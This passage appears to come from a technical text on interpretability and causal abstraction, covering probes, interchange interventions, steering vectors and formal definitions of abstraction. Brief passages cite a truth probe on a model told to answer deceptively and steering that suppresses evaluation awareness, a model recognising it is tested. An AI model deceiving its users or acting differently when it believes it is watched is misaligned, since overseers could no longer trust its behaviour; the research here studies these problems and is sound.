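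In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks need the information that probes find in them. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some only on the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then froze all the networks and trained probes to predict whether a sentence's main verb was in the past or present tense from the network's internal representation of the sentence.

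For one recurrent design, the probe was right 82.79% of the time on the network whose task didn't require tense and 82.93% on the network whose task did, where guessing would give 50%. Most of this information came from the networks' pretrained word embeddings. With random embeddings instead, accuracy fell to about 63% but was still nearly the same for both networks. A further test used artificial strings, half of which had the letter "c" inserted at random. The letter was irrelevant to the task, but probes still detected it well above chance.

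The networks are small by later standards. The experiment shows that a network can carry information its training task doesn't require, but the researchers never intervened on the networks, so the experiment doesn't show that changing this information would leave the output unchanged.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) gave Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model, 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and looked for a direction in its activations that encodes the person's birth year. They found one direction by ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear formula, and another by ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. They found a third by distributed alignment search, which adjusts the direction until interventions along it have the desired effect, regardless of how well the birth year can be read from it.

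They tested each direction with interchange interventions. They replaced only the activation's component along that direction with its value for another person, then checked whether the predicted decade changed to that person's decade.

| Direction found by | Error in reading the birth year | Error in the decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 0.251 | 7.1 |
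| Distributed alignment search | 0.689 | 6.4 |

(Both columns are mean squared errors. The first is in units where always guessing the average year scores 1, and the ridge penalty is the one that did best in the swap test.)

The direction that best predicts the birth year has no effect on the output, since the error is 13.7 with or without the intervention. Overfitting is part of the explanation. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the least-squares probe on 80% of the prompts and tested it on the rest, its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, which would have made a careful researcher suspicious.

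Overfitting cannot explain the result of their second experiment. They fitted the probes to a small transformer that predicts the next symbol generated by a simple random process, using every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so no sequences of those lengths were left unseen. The probes had to recover the probabilities that an ideal predictor would assign to the process's three hidden states. The least-squares probe recovered them about 40 times more accurately than the ridge probe did, but its error under intervention was about 110 times larger.

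The cause is in the formula for the weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, the probe's weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance between the activation in that direction and the target, σ² is the variance of the activation in that direction, n is the number of examples and λ is the ridge penalty, which is zero for least squares. Dividing by a tiny variance gives a huge weight. A direction with a thousandth of another's covariance and a millionth of its variance gets a thousand times the weight. In the small transformer, 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight lay on a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. The probe can amplify such a faint signal and read it, but an edit just large enough to change the reading is far too small to affect the output. A penalty puts a floor under the divisor and removes most of that weight.

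This is the closest example in a trained network to the inert neuron. The other two directions only halve the error in Llama, so none of the three satisfies interventional consistency for birth year.

Ordinary probes can also find inert information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes in an image without error. The network divides the image into patches, keeps a vector of activations for each, and computes its answer from a separate summary vector. In the last layers, a probe on a patch containing a shape could read the total count more than 90% of the time. Yet replacing the patch's activations with those from an image with a different count did not change the answer. The summary vector apparently already contained the information needed for the answer, which left the patches in much the same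 position as the unit a.

A probe can also combine information the model uses with information it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they had told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the activations into thousands of features and ranked them twice, by how closely they align with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Deleting these shared features reversed the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe reversed 6%, and deleting random features reversed 1%. The gap was smaller when they ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, with 12.2% reversed for shared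 features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. The probe-only features therefore affect the model's answers less than the shared ones, but some still affect them.

### What a probe can establish

If an intervention on a has no effect, τ is incorrect because it takes S from a. The network may still compute S elsewhere. Suppose it kept a second copy of x1 + x2 in a unit b and computed y = b + x3. Fixing a would again not change y, but A would correctly describe the network if τ took S from b.

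Researchers often delete the direction that a probe has found and, if the output doesn't change, conclude that the model does not use the variable. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tests this inference on models that track a running state, such as how deeply brackets are nested, by training a new probe after the deletion. In every case checked, the new probe was about as accurate as the old one, so the deletion had not removed the variable. Jiang then took representations that had looked inert and deleted one direction after another until no linear probe did better than chance. This reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3%.

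*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced the technique of removing a property completely and measuring the change in behaviour. It applied the technique to the language model BERT and found that good probing performance for a property does not imply that the model uses it. Jiang's results are consistent with this finding, and show that some readable variables matter a great deal and that one has to remove all of a variable to learn whether it matters.

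A successful probe does show that the information is present at that point in the network. Ravichander and colleagues note that this is what matters when someone else wants to use the representation. In the network with the inert neuron, one could attach a new output unit to a and read x1 + x2 from it, whatever the original network does with that value.

High probe accuracy alone is weak evidence even that the activations encode a variable, because a flexible probe may learn to compute the variable rather than find it there. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes two safeguards. Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word an arbitrary label and tested how well a probe could learn those labels too. If the probe does much better on the real task, its accuracy probably depends partly on the representation. Voita and Titov (2020) measured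 how much information it takes to describe the labels given the representation. At one layer, accuracy was similar for the real task (97.5%) and the arbitrary one (91.9%), but the description lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits, so the real property was much easier to extract.

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that failed probes can be more informative than successful ones. If no linear probe can recover S from a layer, then no linear τ can map that layer to S, and one can reject all such alignments without intervening. In the middle layers of Huang and Chang's network, for example, probes did poorly at reading the total count from the patches, but swapping a patch's activations between images with one and two shapes changed the answer from 1 to 2 or back. The patches affect the count without holding an accurate copy of it, as the weak probes had suggested. In a test with three shapes, moving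 one patch's activations into an image with a single shape raised the answer to 2 and never to 3. The swaps between one and two shapes could not show this on their own, because their results also fit a network in which each patch stores the count.

Probes can also supply alignments to test by intervention. Emneby and colleagues fitted ridge probes to read the birth year and used interventions only to choose the penalty size. The direction they chose was 26° from the one distributed alignment search found by training on interventions, while the least-squares direction was 85° from it.

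## How can a description match under intervention and misdescribe the undisturbed run?

Interventions can also miss errors. Suppose a network has one hidden unit, h = x1 + x2 + 1, and an output, y = h + x3. We describe it with algorithm A, which computes S = x1 + x2 and then Y = S + x3, and we take S from h and Y from y. If we fix h at any value s, the network outputs s + x3, exactly as A does with S fixed at s. But without intervention, on the input (1, 3, 5), the network computes h = 5 and y = 10, while A computes S = 4 and Y = 9. This *offset network* gets every sum wrong by one, and fixing h never reveals the error.

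An *override network* is harder to catch. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 10. The hidden unit h is 0 on all of them, and the output is

y = x3 + h if h is not 0, and y = x1 + x2 + x3 if h is 0.

Without intervention, this network always outputs the correct sum. Fixing h at 9 on the input (1, 3, 5) gives 14, as A predicts, and A's predictions also hold for every other value S can take, from 2 to 20. But h never carries the sum of x1 and x2 in an ordinary run.

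| Run on (1, 3, 5) | Algorithm A | Offset network | Override network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | S = 4, Y = 9 | h = 5, y = 10 | h = 0, y = 9 |
| Intermediate value fixed at 9 | S = 9, Y = 14 | h = 9, y = 14 | h = 9, y = 14 |
| Intermediate value copied from the run on (4, 5, 6) | S = 9, Y = 14 | h = 10, y = 15 | h = 0, y = 9 |

Fixing a variable tests its effects but bypasses the function that normally computes it. Any network of the form h = g(x1, x2) and y = h + x3 would therefore pass the same test when h is fixed, whether g adds its inputs, multiplies them or always returns 7. Interventions on the hidden unit don't determine how it depends on the inputs, just as undisturbed runs didn't determine how the output depended on the hidden unit in the inert neuron example.

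An intervention can test g only if it leaves h free, as the empty intervention and fixing y alone both do. With y fixed at 20, h is still 5 in the offset network and 0 in the override network, while S is 4 in A. Each network is therefore interventionally consistent with A only for interventions that fix h. Both networks fail Sun and Toneva's separate observational equation, provided one checks S as well as Y. If one compared only outputs, the override network would pass on its ordinary runs and on every run with h set between 2 and 20.

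An interchange intervention reveals the mismatch in both networks, as the last row of the table shows, because it inserts a value from an undisturbed run on the source input. That run still uses the function that is removed when h is fixed at a chosen number. In the offset network, the copied value therefore includes the surplus 1. The value copied in the override network is always 0, so the swap changes nothing.

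For the offset network, an alignment map τ that subtracts 1 from both h and y would make everything match, but it would translate an actual output of 10 into 9. If τ subtracts 1 only from h, the undisturbed output is still wrong and the interventions now fail too. For example, fixing h at 9 translates to fixing S at 8, for which A predicts 13, but the network outputs 14. It is better to change the algorithm to S = x1 + x2 + 1.

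For the override network, no function of h alone can recover S, since h is constant without intervention. One could take S from h when h is not 0 and from x1 + x2 otherwise, but then τ does the addition that the hidden unit was supposed to do. Beckers and Halpern's strictest definition, *constructive abstraction*, divides the low-level variables into separate groups and lets each high-level variable depend on only one group. This excludes the map, because x1 and x2 already belong to the algorithm's inputs.

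### Lists without the undisturbed run

Beckers and Halpern give an example in which two models agree under every allowed intervention but behave differently without intervention. Both models have two binary variables, X1 and X2, and two binary inputs, U1 and U2. In both, X1 takes the value of U1. X2 copies X1 in the first model but takes the value of U2 in the second, so the second model's variables are independent. The allowed interventions fix only X1 in the first model, and fix X1 and X2 together at the same value in the second. The map τ leaves every state unchanged, and ω matches "fix X1 at 1" with "fix X1 and X2 at 1", and likewise for 0.

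| Situation | X2 copies X1 | X2 is independent |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed intervention with value 1 | Fix X1 at 1: result (1, 1) | Fix both at 1: result (1, 1) |
| Allowed intervention with value 0 | Fix X1 at 0: result (0, 0) | Fix both at 0: result (0, 0) |
| No intervention, U1 = 1 and U2 = 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

The agreement holds for every setting of the inputs and in both directions, so each model would count as a higher-level description of the other. But if the inputs are independent fair coins, then without intervention X1 and X2 are always equal in the first model and equal only half the time in the second.

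The map ω produces this agreement. In the first model, the experimenter sets X1, and the model's own equation makes X2 match. The second model has no such equation, so ω pairs this intervention with one that sets both X1 and X2. Beckers and Halpern object that if τ changes nothing, ω should change nothing either. "Fix X1 at 0" would then correspond to itself, which gives (0, 0) in the first model and (0, 1) in the second whenever U2 = 1.

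Their remedy depends on which interventions are on the lists. Suppose both models allow only interventions that fix X1 and X2 at the same value. Then ω can be the identity, and the two models agree again, because each intervention removes every function in which they differ. A well-behaved ω cannot help if every intervention on the list replaces all the mechanisms.

In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, ω is derived from τ, but the high-level model still doesn't fit the undisturbed run. This is the earlier example with three independent low-level variables, X1, X2 and X3, where τ sets Y1 to 1 if X1 or X3 is 1 and sets Y2 to 1 if X2 or X3 is 1. In the high-level model, Y1 and Y2 each copy a separate input. The match fails if the list of interventions contains both the empty intervention and X3 ← 0 ("fix X3 at 0").

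To see why, consider how τ translates X3 ← 0. With X3 at 0, Y1 equals X1 and Y2 equals X2, so all four combinations of Y1 and Y2 remain possible. The intervention restricts nothing at the high level and therefore translates to the empty intervention ∅. The low-level empty intervention translates to ∅ as well. For each setting u of the low-level inputs, which Beckers and Halpern call a *context*, the consistency condition now makes two demands:

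τ(M_L(u, ∅)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ∅)

τ(M_L(u, X3 ← 0)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ∅).

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides would have to be equal. In the context u = (0, 0, 1), the low-level model without intervention is in the state (0, 0, 1), which translates to Y1 = Y2 = 1. With X3 fixed at 0, its state is (0, 0, 0), which translates to Y1 = Y2 = 0. Since the high-level model only copies its inputs, τ_U would have to send the context (0, 0, 1) to both (1, 1) and (0, 0).

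Each demand can be met separately. The map that sends u to (u1 or u3, u2 or u3) works for the empty intervention, and the map that sends u to (u1, u2) works for X3 ← 0. The two maps disagree in three of the eight contexts, so no single map of contexts works for both interventions. The probabilities conflict too. If the low-level inputs are independent fair coin flips, the probability that Y1 and Y2 are both 0 must be 1/8 for the undisturbed run and 1/4 with X3 set to 0, but the undisturbed high-level model has only one distribution.

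One of the two demands must be dropped. Beckers and Halpern include X3 ← 0 in every intervention, which drops the undisturbed run and makes the high-level model a correct account of a system in which X3 is always fixed at 0. Keeping the empty intervention and allowing only interventions that fix variables at 1 would work equally well. The map to (u1 or u3, u2 or u3) then satisfies every equation, and the same high-level model correctly describes the undisturbed system.

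Beckers and Halpern choose the second kind of remedy in a physical example. The low-level model of an object has its velocity, height and mass, and the high-level model has its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing only the mass leaves any pair of energies possible, so it translates to doing nothing in the high-level model. Yet doubling the mass at the same velocity and height doubles both energies. They therefore leave out interventions on mass alone and keep the empty intervention and those that fix all three variables.

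### Steering

Steering a language model means adding a vector to its activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it refuse requests or talk about a chosen subject. Even if adding a vector v changes the output as expected, the model itself may not use v to represent refusal or the subject. In the override network, for example, adding 9 to h changes the output to x3 + 9 on every input, but h plays no part in any sum that the network computes without intervention.

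Geiger and colleagues describe this possibility in general terms. A successful interchange analysis implies that one can control the network, but the reverse doesn't hold, because steering can push activations to values that no input produces. Steering may even act on activations that are the same for every input, in which case swapping them between inputs has no effect.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) say that a successful steering experiment finds a "control handle". Someone who says the model has a "refusal variable" is also claiming that this variable takes part in the model's own computation. The steering vector may instead mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as asserting more than the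 method had shown. They attributed this mostly to unsettled terminology.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests whether steering recreates the internal state a model reaches by itself. It uses Function Vectors, a common kind of steering vector. A prompt gives ten worked examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. A shuffled prompt pairs the same words with the wrong answers, so the examples no longer show the task. To build the vector, the researchers found the attention heads (components that move information between words) whose outputs helped most on shuffled prompts, then averaged those heads' outputs over 45 correct prompts. Adding the vector to a run on a shuffled prompt moves the model back towards the right answer.

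If the steering vector works by recreating the state that a correct prompt produces, copying that state into the same place should also work. So should shortening the vector to the size of the natural difference between that state and the unsteered one. Shih and colleagues tested both predictions on a Qwen model putting verbs into the past tense and a Llama model translating into Spanish. They chose the layer and steering strength on separate data, then tested each model on 64 new prompts.

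Each intervention's score measures how far it raised the log-probability of the target answer relative to an alternative. A score of 100% is the gain from copying the correct prompt's activations at the final word into the chosen layer and all later ones. Because this includes the last layer, the model produces the output it would have given on the correct prompt.

| Intervention at the chosen layer only | Qwen | Llama |
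|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | –1.5% |
| Add the steering vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the steering vector at full strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |

At full strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. This is close to the pattern in the override network, where inserting values that arise naturally at that point has almost no effect, but inserting a value far outside the natural range produces the answer.

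The vector's length alone doesn't explain the effect. In Llama, four other vectors of the same length scored between –32% and 9%, so direction mattered a great deal. In Qwen, a random vector scored 17.5%, but three others scored between 61% and 67%, better than the vector built for the task. One of those three was the Function Vector of a different task, which makes it hard to argue that the Qwen vector writes "past tense" into the model.

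The experiment covers one task and one layer per model, both chosen because steering worked well there. The state that a correct prompt produces may be spread over several words or layers, in which case copying one activation would miss it. Later layers might also convert the oversized vector into something the model normally uses. Shih and colleagues tested for this by adding the vector and then subtracting it at a later layer. Early subtraction removed the task-specific effect, so they found no sign that the model had quickly converted the vector into a lasting state of its own.

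They also found an edit that does seem to change a state the model uses. They fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter language models to follow a sequence of moves in a small abstract puzzle and write down the state after each move. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They shifted the model's internal representation of a written bit by the average difference between the representations of its two values, and left the text unchanged. If the model computes from the edited bit, the next bit it writes should be the one the next move produces from the edited state.

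In the main model, this happened 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for similar edits in random directions. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the upcoming move, the next bit changed to suit the new move, which would not happen if the vector merely pushed the model towards a particular answer.

Function Vector steering on the first version of the puzzle reached the target 64% of the time, not far behind the edit's 80%. But only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the directions that the edit used. Someone who saw only the success rates could easily have thought the two interventions were the same.

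### Directions that read and directions that steer

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested whether the best directions for reading a concept are also the best for steering it. In three families of models, it compared a continuous range of directions, from one suited to telling two classes of text apart to the difference between the classes' average activations, the usual choice for steering. With side effects held equal, the best direction for reading a concept was not the best for steering it. The best position in the range for steering also varied with the concept, the layer and the texts.

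Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a similar split among the features of sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many directions. They sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models, 2,600 in the smaller and 4,200 in the larger. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that its direction most directly promotes. An input score measured how often the tokens that activate the feature appear on this list, and an output score measured how much amplifying the feature makes the model favour tokens on the list. Few features scored high on both. Features in early layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in late layers tended to show the reverse.

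Choosing features by output score improved steering, raising the score on an existing benchmark from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement, but that is relative to the lower scores another team had published for unselected features.

The model may still use a feature that has a low output score. One early feature responds to the word "primary", and amplifying it hardly ever makes the model write "primary". With strong amplification, the model writes "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". We would expect this if the feature stands for "the last word was *primary*" and later layers use it. The output score misses this effect because it measures whether the feature's own words appear in the output. Conversely, a late feature that makes the model write about hair may also be active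 in ordinary runs whenever the model is about to mention hair. The scores don't show whether it is, so they separate two roles a feature can play without showing which features the model uses.

The same directions can serve for both reading and steering a network. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) trained a small set of directions so that swapping activations along them between prompts would change the answer as specified, and so that an investigator could also request an answer directly. After this combined training, requests produced the intended answer in 94.8% of new cases. They also worked better than swaps from real prompts at the same place in the network. This advantage is useful for control but weakens the evidence about mechanism, because part of the success may come from activations that no real prompt produces.

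### When control is all one wants

Some researchers would reply that none of this matters if the steering works. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and now measures progress by results on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the problems it ultimately wants to solve. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supports this approach with Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In that work, simple steering worked better than complex methods on a Claude Sonnet model.

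The reply is right if the aim is only to control the network. When x3 is 5, setting h to 9 always makes the override network output 14, whatever values h takes in ordinary runs. Geiger and colleagues point out that causal abstraction lets one define ω on steering interventions only, and that the resulting analysis may show how to control the network without uncovering how it reasons.

Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They note that steering vectors can become miscalibrated on unfamiliar inputs. This worry doesn't apply to the offset and override networks, because we know their equations. In a trained model, we have to find out over what range a vector works.

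Many uses of steering also depend on what the model does when nobody steers it. Someone who monitored h in the override network to predict the sum would read 0 on every input. Suppressing evaluation awareness raises the same difficulty if the purpose is to learn how the model behaves when it believes a situation is real. The steered behaviour is good evidence of that only if the vector puts the model into a state like the one it reaches in real use, and a vector dozens of times larger than any natural difference may not do so.

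## Which interventions and which inputs must be covered?

The network with the inert neuron matches algorithm A if nobody intervenes, and the offset network matches it if every intervention fixes the hidden unit. Both conditions therefore depend on which interventions are included. They also depend on which inputs are included, since a network can match an algorithm on the inputs in one data set and on no others. Beckers and Halpern define four increasingly strict notions of abstraction, each of which removes some of the freedom that lets a wrong description pass.

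### Every distribution over the inputs

Exact transformation, the probabilistic condition of Rubenstein and colleagues, requires a match for only one probability distribution over the inputs. Suppose a network adds x1, x2 and x3 correctly, and x1 and x2 happen to be equal in all the data. If τ leaves the inputs unchanged, the algorithm S = 2·x1, Y = S + x3 describes the network exactly for that distribution.

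A *uniform transformation* closes the loophole by requiring that, for every distribution over the low-level inputs, some distribution over the high-level inputs makes the models match under every listed intervention. That includes the distribution that puts all the probability on (1, 3, 5), where the network's intermediate sum is 4 and the algorithm's is 2.

Putting all the probability on one input also explains why the requirement amounts to a match on each input separately. If input u has probability 1, each listed intervention leads to one low-level state with certainty. For each intervention, the matching high-level distribution must then give probability 1 to the set of inputs that lead to the translation of that state. If the list of interventions is countable, at least one high-level input works for all of them, and τ_U can send u to it.

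### Every high-level state

A uniform transformation can still have a high-level model that is mostly invented. Beckers and Halpern take an arbitrary model, which could be algorithm A, and build a larger one by adding an input U* and a variable X* that copies U*. Every other variable in the larger model depends on X*. The larger model computes what A computes when X* is 1, but can do anything when X* is 0, such as always answer 7.

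We can now treat A as the low-level model and the larger model as its abstraction. The map τ takes each state of A and adds "X* = 1", and ω leaves every intervention unchanged. For any distribution over A's inputs, we can give the larger model the same distribution and set U* to 1 with certainty. The two models then match, whatever the equations for X* = 0 are.

Beckers and Halpern object that the supposed abstraction is more detailed than the model it abstracts from. They therefore require τ to be surjective, so that every high-level state translates some low-level state. The example fails this requirement because no state of A translates to one with X* = 0.

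The switch could also be an input, with no X* and with equations that depend directly on U*. Then τ can leave A's states unchanged and is surjective, but the behaviour for U* = 0 is still arbitrary. Also requiring τ_U to be surjective excludes this case, because no input of A corresponds to U* = 0.

A *τ-abstraction* meets both requirements and also requires that ω be the map derived from τ and that the high-level list contain exactly the translations of the low-level interventions. This stops anyone from pairing "fix X1" with "fix X1 and X2" to make two different models agree.

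Deriving ω also shows which interventions have no translation. Beckers and Halpern describe an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the high-level model keeps only each group's total. Making voter 3 vote yes rules out a total of 0 for the first group but leaves every total from 1 to 33 possible. This restricts the total without fixing it, so the intervention has no high-level counterpart. Setting all 33 votes in the group does have a counterpart, because it fixes the total.

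### Every intervention that has a translation

The list of interventions for a τ-abstraction can still be very short. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) gives an example with a single low-level variable, a number from 1 to 4. The high-level model has two independent bits that encode the number (1 is 00, 2 is 01, 3 is 10 and 4 is 11). The only listed interventions set the number, and each translates to setting both bits. The models agree under every listed intervention. But a reader of the high-level model will expect to be able to fix the second bit at 0 while the first stays random, and no listed intervention does that.

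Under *strong abstraction*, the modeller no longer chooses the list of interventions. Every high-level intervention must have a low-level counterpart, which excludes the two bits. The match must also hold for every low-level intervention that can be translated using τ. In the network with the inert neuron, "fix a at 9" translates to "fix S at 9", so it must be included. The empty intervention translates to itself whenever τ is surjective, so the undisturbed run is always on the list, which excludes the offset network.

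Strong abstraction requires the two models to match on every intervention that has a translation, which is sometimes too strict. In Beckers and Halpern's model of a moving object, fixing only the mass translates to doing nothing, although it changes both kinetic and potential energy. Doing nothing still counts as a translation, so strong abstraction includes this intervention and the match fails.

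Other interventions also cause problems. Fixing the velocity at 1 and the mass at 10 translates to fixing the kinetic energy, ½mv², at 5. Fixing the kinetic energy should not affect the potential energy, but the new mass changes it. These problems don't make energy a bad description of a moving object, and Beckers and Halpern settle for a τ-abstraction that allows fewer interventions.

The same difficulty arises in neural networks. In the hand-built network that compares two pairs of bits, two units hold (0, 0) if the first pair matches and (1, 0) or (0, 1) if it doesn't. Fixing only the first unit at 0 leaves both a match and a mismatch possible, so it translates to doing nothing. But if the units hold (1, 0), it changes them to (0, 0), which turns a mismatch into a match. Fixing units in the network's second hidden layer, which τ ignores, also translates to doing nothing but can change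 the answer. Taken literally, strong abstraction therefore fails whenever τ skips a layer on which the output depends, and most proposed descriptions of networks skip many layers.

High-level variables that overlap cause a different failure. Beckers and Halpern take a grid of 100 by 100 pixels and use two high-level variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. If the upper count is set to 4,000, at least 1,500 of those pixels must be in the upper left quarter, because the upper right quarter holds only 2,500. The left count then cannot fall below 1,500. No low-level intervention fixes one count and leaves the other unrestricted. A model with a single count for the two halves together avoids this problem.

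### A separate group for each variable

*Constructive abstraction* also requires separate groups of variables, which stopped τ from using the override network's inputs twice. It rules out the two energies too, because both depend on the mass, and the two pixel counts, because they share a quarter of the grid. Variables that τ ignores go into a leftover group.

Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, strong abstraction implies that each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables. Schooltink and Zennaro (2024), in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*, show that constructive abstraction is equivalent to a notion of abstraction from a separate line of work that uses one map between variables and further maps between their values. Their consistency condition covers every set of high-level variables, and they prove that in this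 framework interventional consistency implies observational consistency.

A trained network often spreads several variables over the same neurons, so we can't expect each variable to have its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small model that outputs 1 if two input bits are both 1. Its two hidden units hold the bits rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes both bits. Rotating the coordinates back gives a model with the same behaviour and one bit per coordinate. The groups can then be formed from the new coordinates instead of the neurons. Each variable still needs a separate group, but whether this is possible now depends on which changes of coordinates are permitted.

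### Two inputs that are always equal

Even a full list of interventions may not reveal an error if there are too few inputs. Consider a network with two input bits, X1 and X2. X3 copies X1, X4 copies X2, and the output X5 copies X3, so the output depends only on X1. But suppose the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so X1 and X2 are always equal.

In the proposed algorithm, Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. The map τ takes Y1 from X2 (the wrong input), Y2 from X3, and Y3 from X5. The interventions are the empty one and those that fix X3, which correspond to fixing Y2.

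| Run | Network (X1 to X5) | After τ | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (0, 0), X3 fixed at 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1), X3 fixed at 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

On the first four rows, the description satisfies observational and interventional consistency even though it has the wrong cause. On the new input (1, 0), it predicts an output of 0, but the network outputs 1.

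A description that names the wrong input is no use for predicting unseen cases, even if it makes no mistakes on the two inputs it is about. Predicting unseen cases is much of the reason for wanting a description.

Another reply, that causal claims always depend on assumptions about the inputs, makes the puzzle look like a problem of generalisation, but the description already misidentifies the cause on (0, 0) and (1, 1). The reply is correct that a match on a finite list of inputs guarantees nothing about further inputs. Suppose an algorithm correctly describes a network on such a list, and the inputs on the list are numbered. We can build a second network that also receives the number, ignores it for every input on the list, and adds 1 to all its values for any other number. The algorithm describes the second network just as well on the list but fails outside it.

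A more accommodating view allows an explanation to cover only a narrow range of inputs, provided that the range is stated. Networks can learn mechanisms that work on nearly every input but fail on adversarial examples, and an account of their typical behaviour is still useful. With the condition "x1 = x2" attached, the algorithm above predicts the output correctly, but it is still wrong about which input the output depends on.

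On these two inputs, however, "take Y1 from X1" and "take Y1 from X2" are the same function, so no definition based only on the values τ returns can distinguish them. The description qualifies as a constructive abstraction if we treat the pair (X1, X2) as one variable with two possible values. It fails strong abstraction if we treat X1 and X2 as separate variables, because "fix X2 at 1" then translates to "fix Y1 at 1", and on the input (0, 0) the network still outputs 0 while the algorithm outputs 1.

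The remedy is therefore to vary the inputs separately, even if they always vary together in the data. This is easy with two bits, but with images or text someone has to notice that two properties always occur together and construct inputs that separate them, as with the image classifiers that relied on the colour of the ink.

### When every failed test is disqualified

A longer list of interventions doesn't help if one decides which belong on it after seeing the results. Jørgensen and colleagues introduce the problem with a dialogue. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells him to set B to 5 and predicts that A will keep its usual distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries something else, A keeps its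 usual distribution, and she declares her model confirmed.

Someone who believed that B causes A could have defended that model in the same way. In Omar's data, the model predicts that A will have mean 2.5 and variance 0.5 when B is set to 5, and they could reject every action that gave a different result.

Jørgensen and colleagues use causal Bayesian networks, in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on its parents. An intervention replaces some of these distributions. An *interpretation* specifies which actions in the world count as which interventions in the model. A model is *interventionally valid* under an interpretation if every action that counts as an intervention has the effects the model predicts for that intervention.

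Under Sofia's interpretation, an action counts as an intervention on B if it sets B as specified, does not change how any other variable depends on its parents, and creates no dependence that the model's graph rules out. An action meets all these requirements exactly when it produces the distribution the model predicts. Every model that fits the observational distribution is therefore interventionally valid, and no experiment can refute it.

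The circular interpretation can protect a model of total cholesterol from counterexamples. In a simplified version with continuous scores, LDL and HDL each have mean 0, and heart disease has mean 2·LDL − HDL. A model that keeps only the total fits the undisturbed data and predicts that raising the total by 1 will raise the disease score by 0.5. Raising LDL by 1 raises the total by 1, but it raises the disease score by 2. Under the circular interpretation, this is not a counterexample, because the action has also changed how heart disease depends on the total. An action that raises the total by 1 counts as an intervention on the total alone only if it raises LDL and HDL by 0.5 each, which raises the disease score by the predicted 0.5.

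Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the circularity is hard to avoid. They state four requirements, each of which seems reasonable:

- **D1:** If an action produces the distribution that the model predicts for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- **D2:** An action doesn't count as two interventions for which the model predicts different distributions.
- **D3:** Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on what else is on the list.
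- **D4:** An action that creates dependencies the graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

Any interpretation that meets D1 through D4 is the circular one, at least for actions that change the distribution. Suppose an action counts as intervention d. Its result fits the graph by D4, so some intervention b, which may replace every mechanism in the model, predicts that result exactly. If we add b to the list, the action counts as b by D1 and still counts as d by D3. Then b and d must predict the same distribution by D2, so the action has exactly the effects that the model predicts for d.

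To allow a model to fail, one has to give up a requirement. The main alternatives are as follows.

| Which actions count | Gives up | What can refute a model |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that make each target variable independent of its parents | D1 | An action that does this to some variables and also changes how another depends on its parents |
| Any that set the target variables as specified and change how they behave, whatever else happens | D2 | An action that behaves like an intervention on several variables at once |
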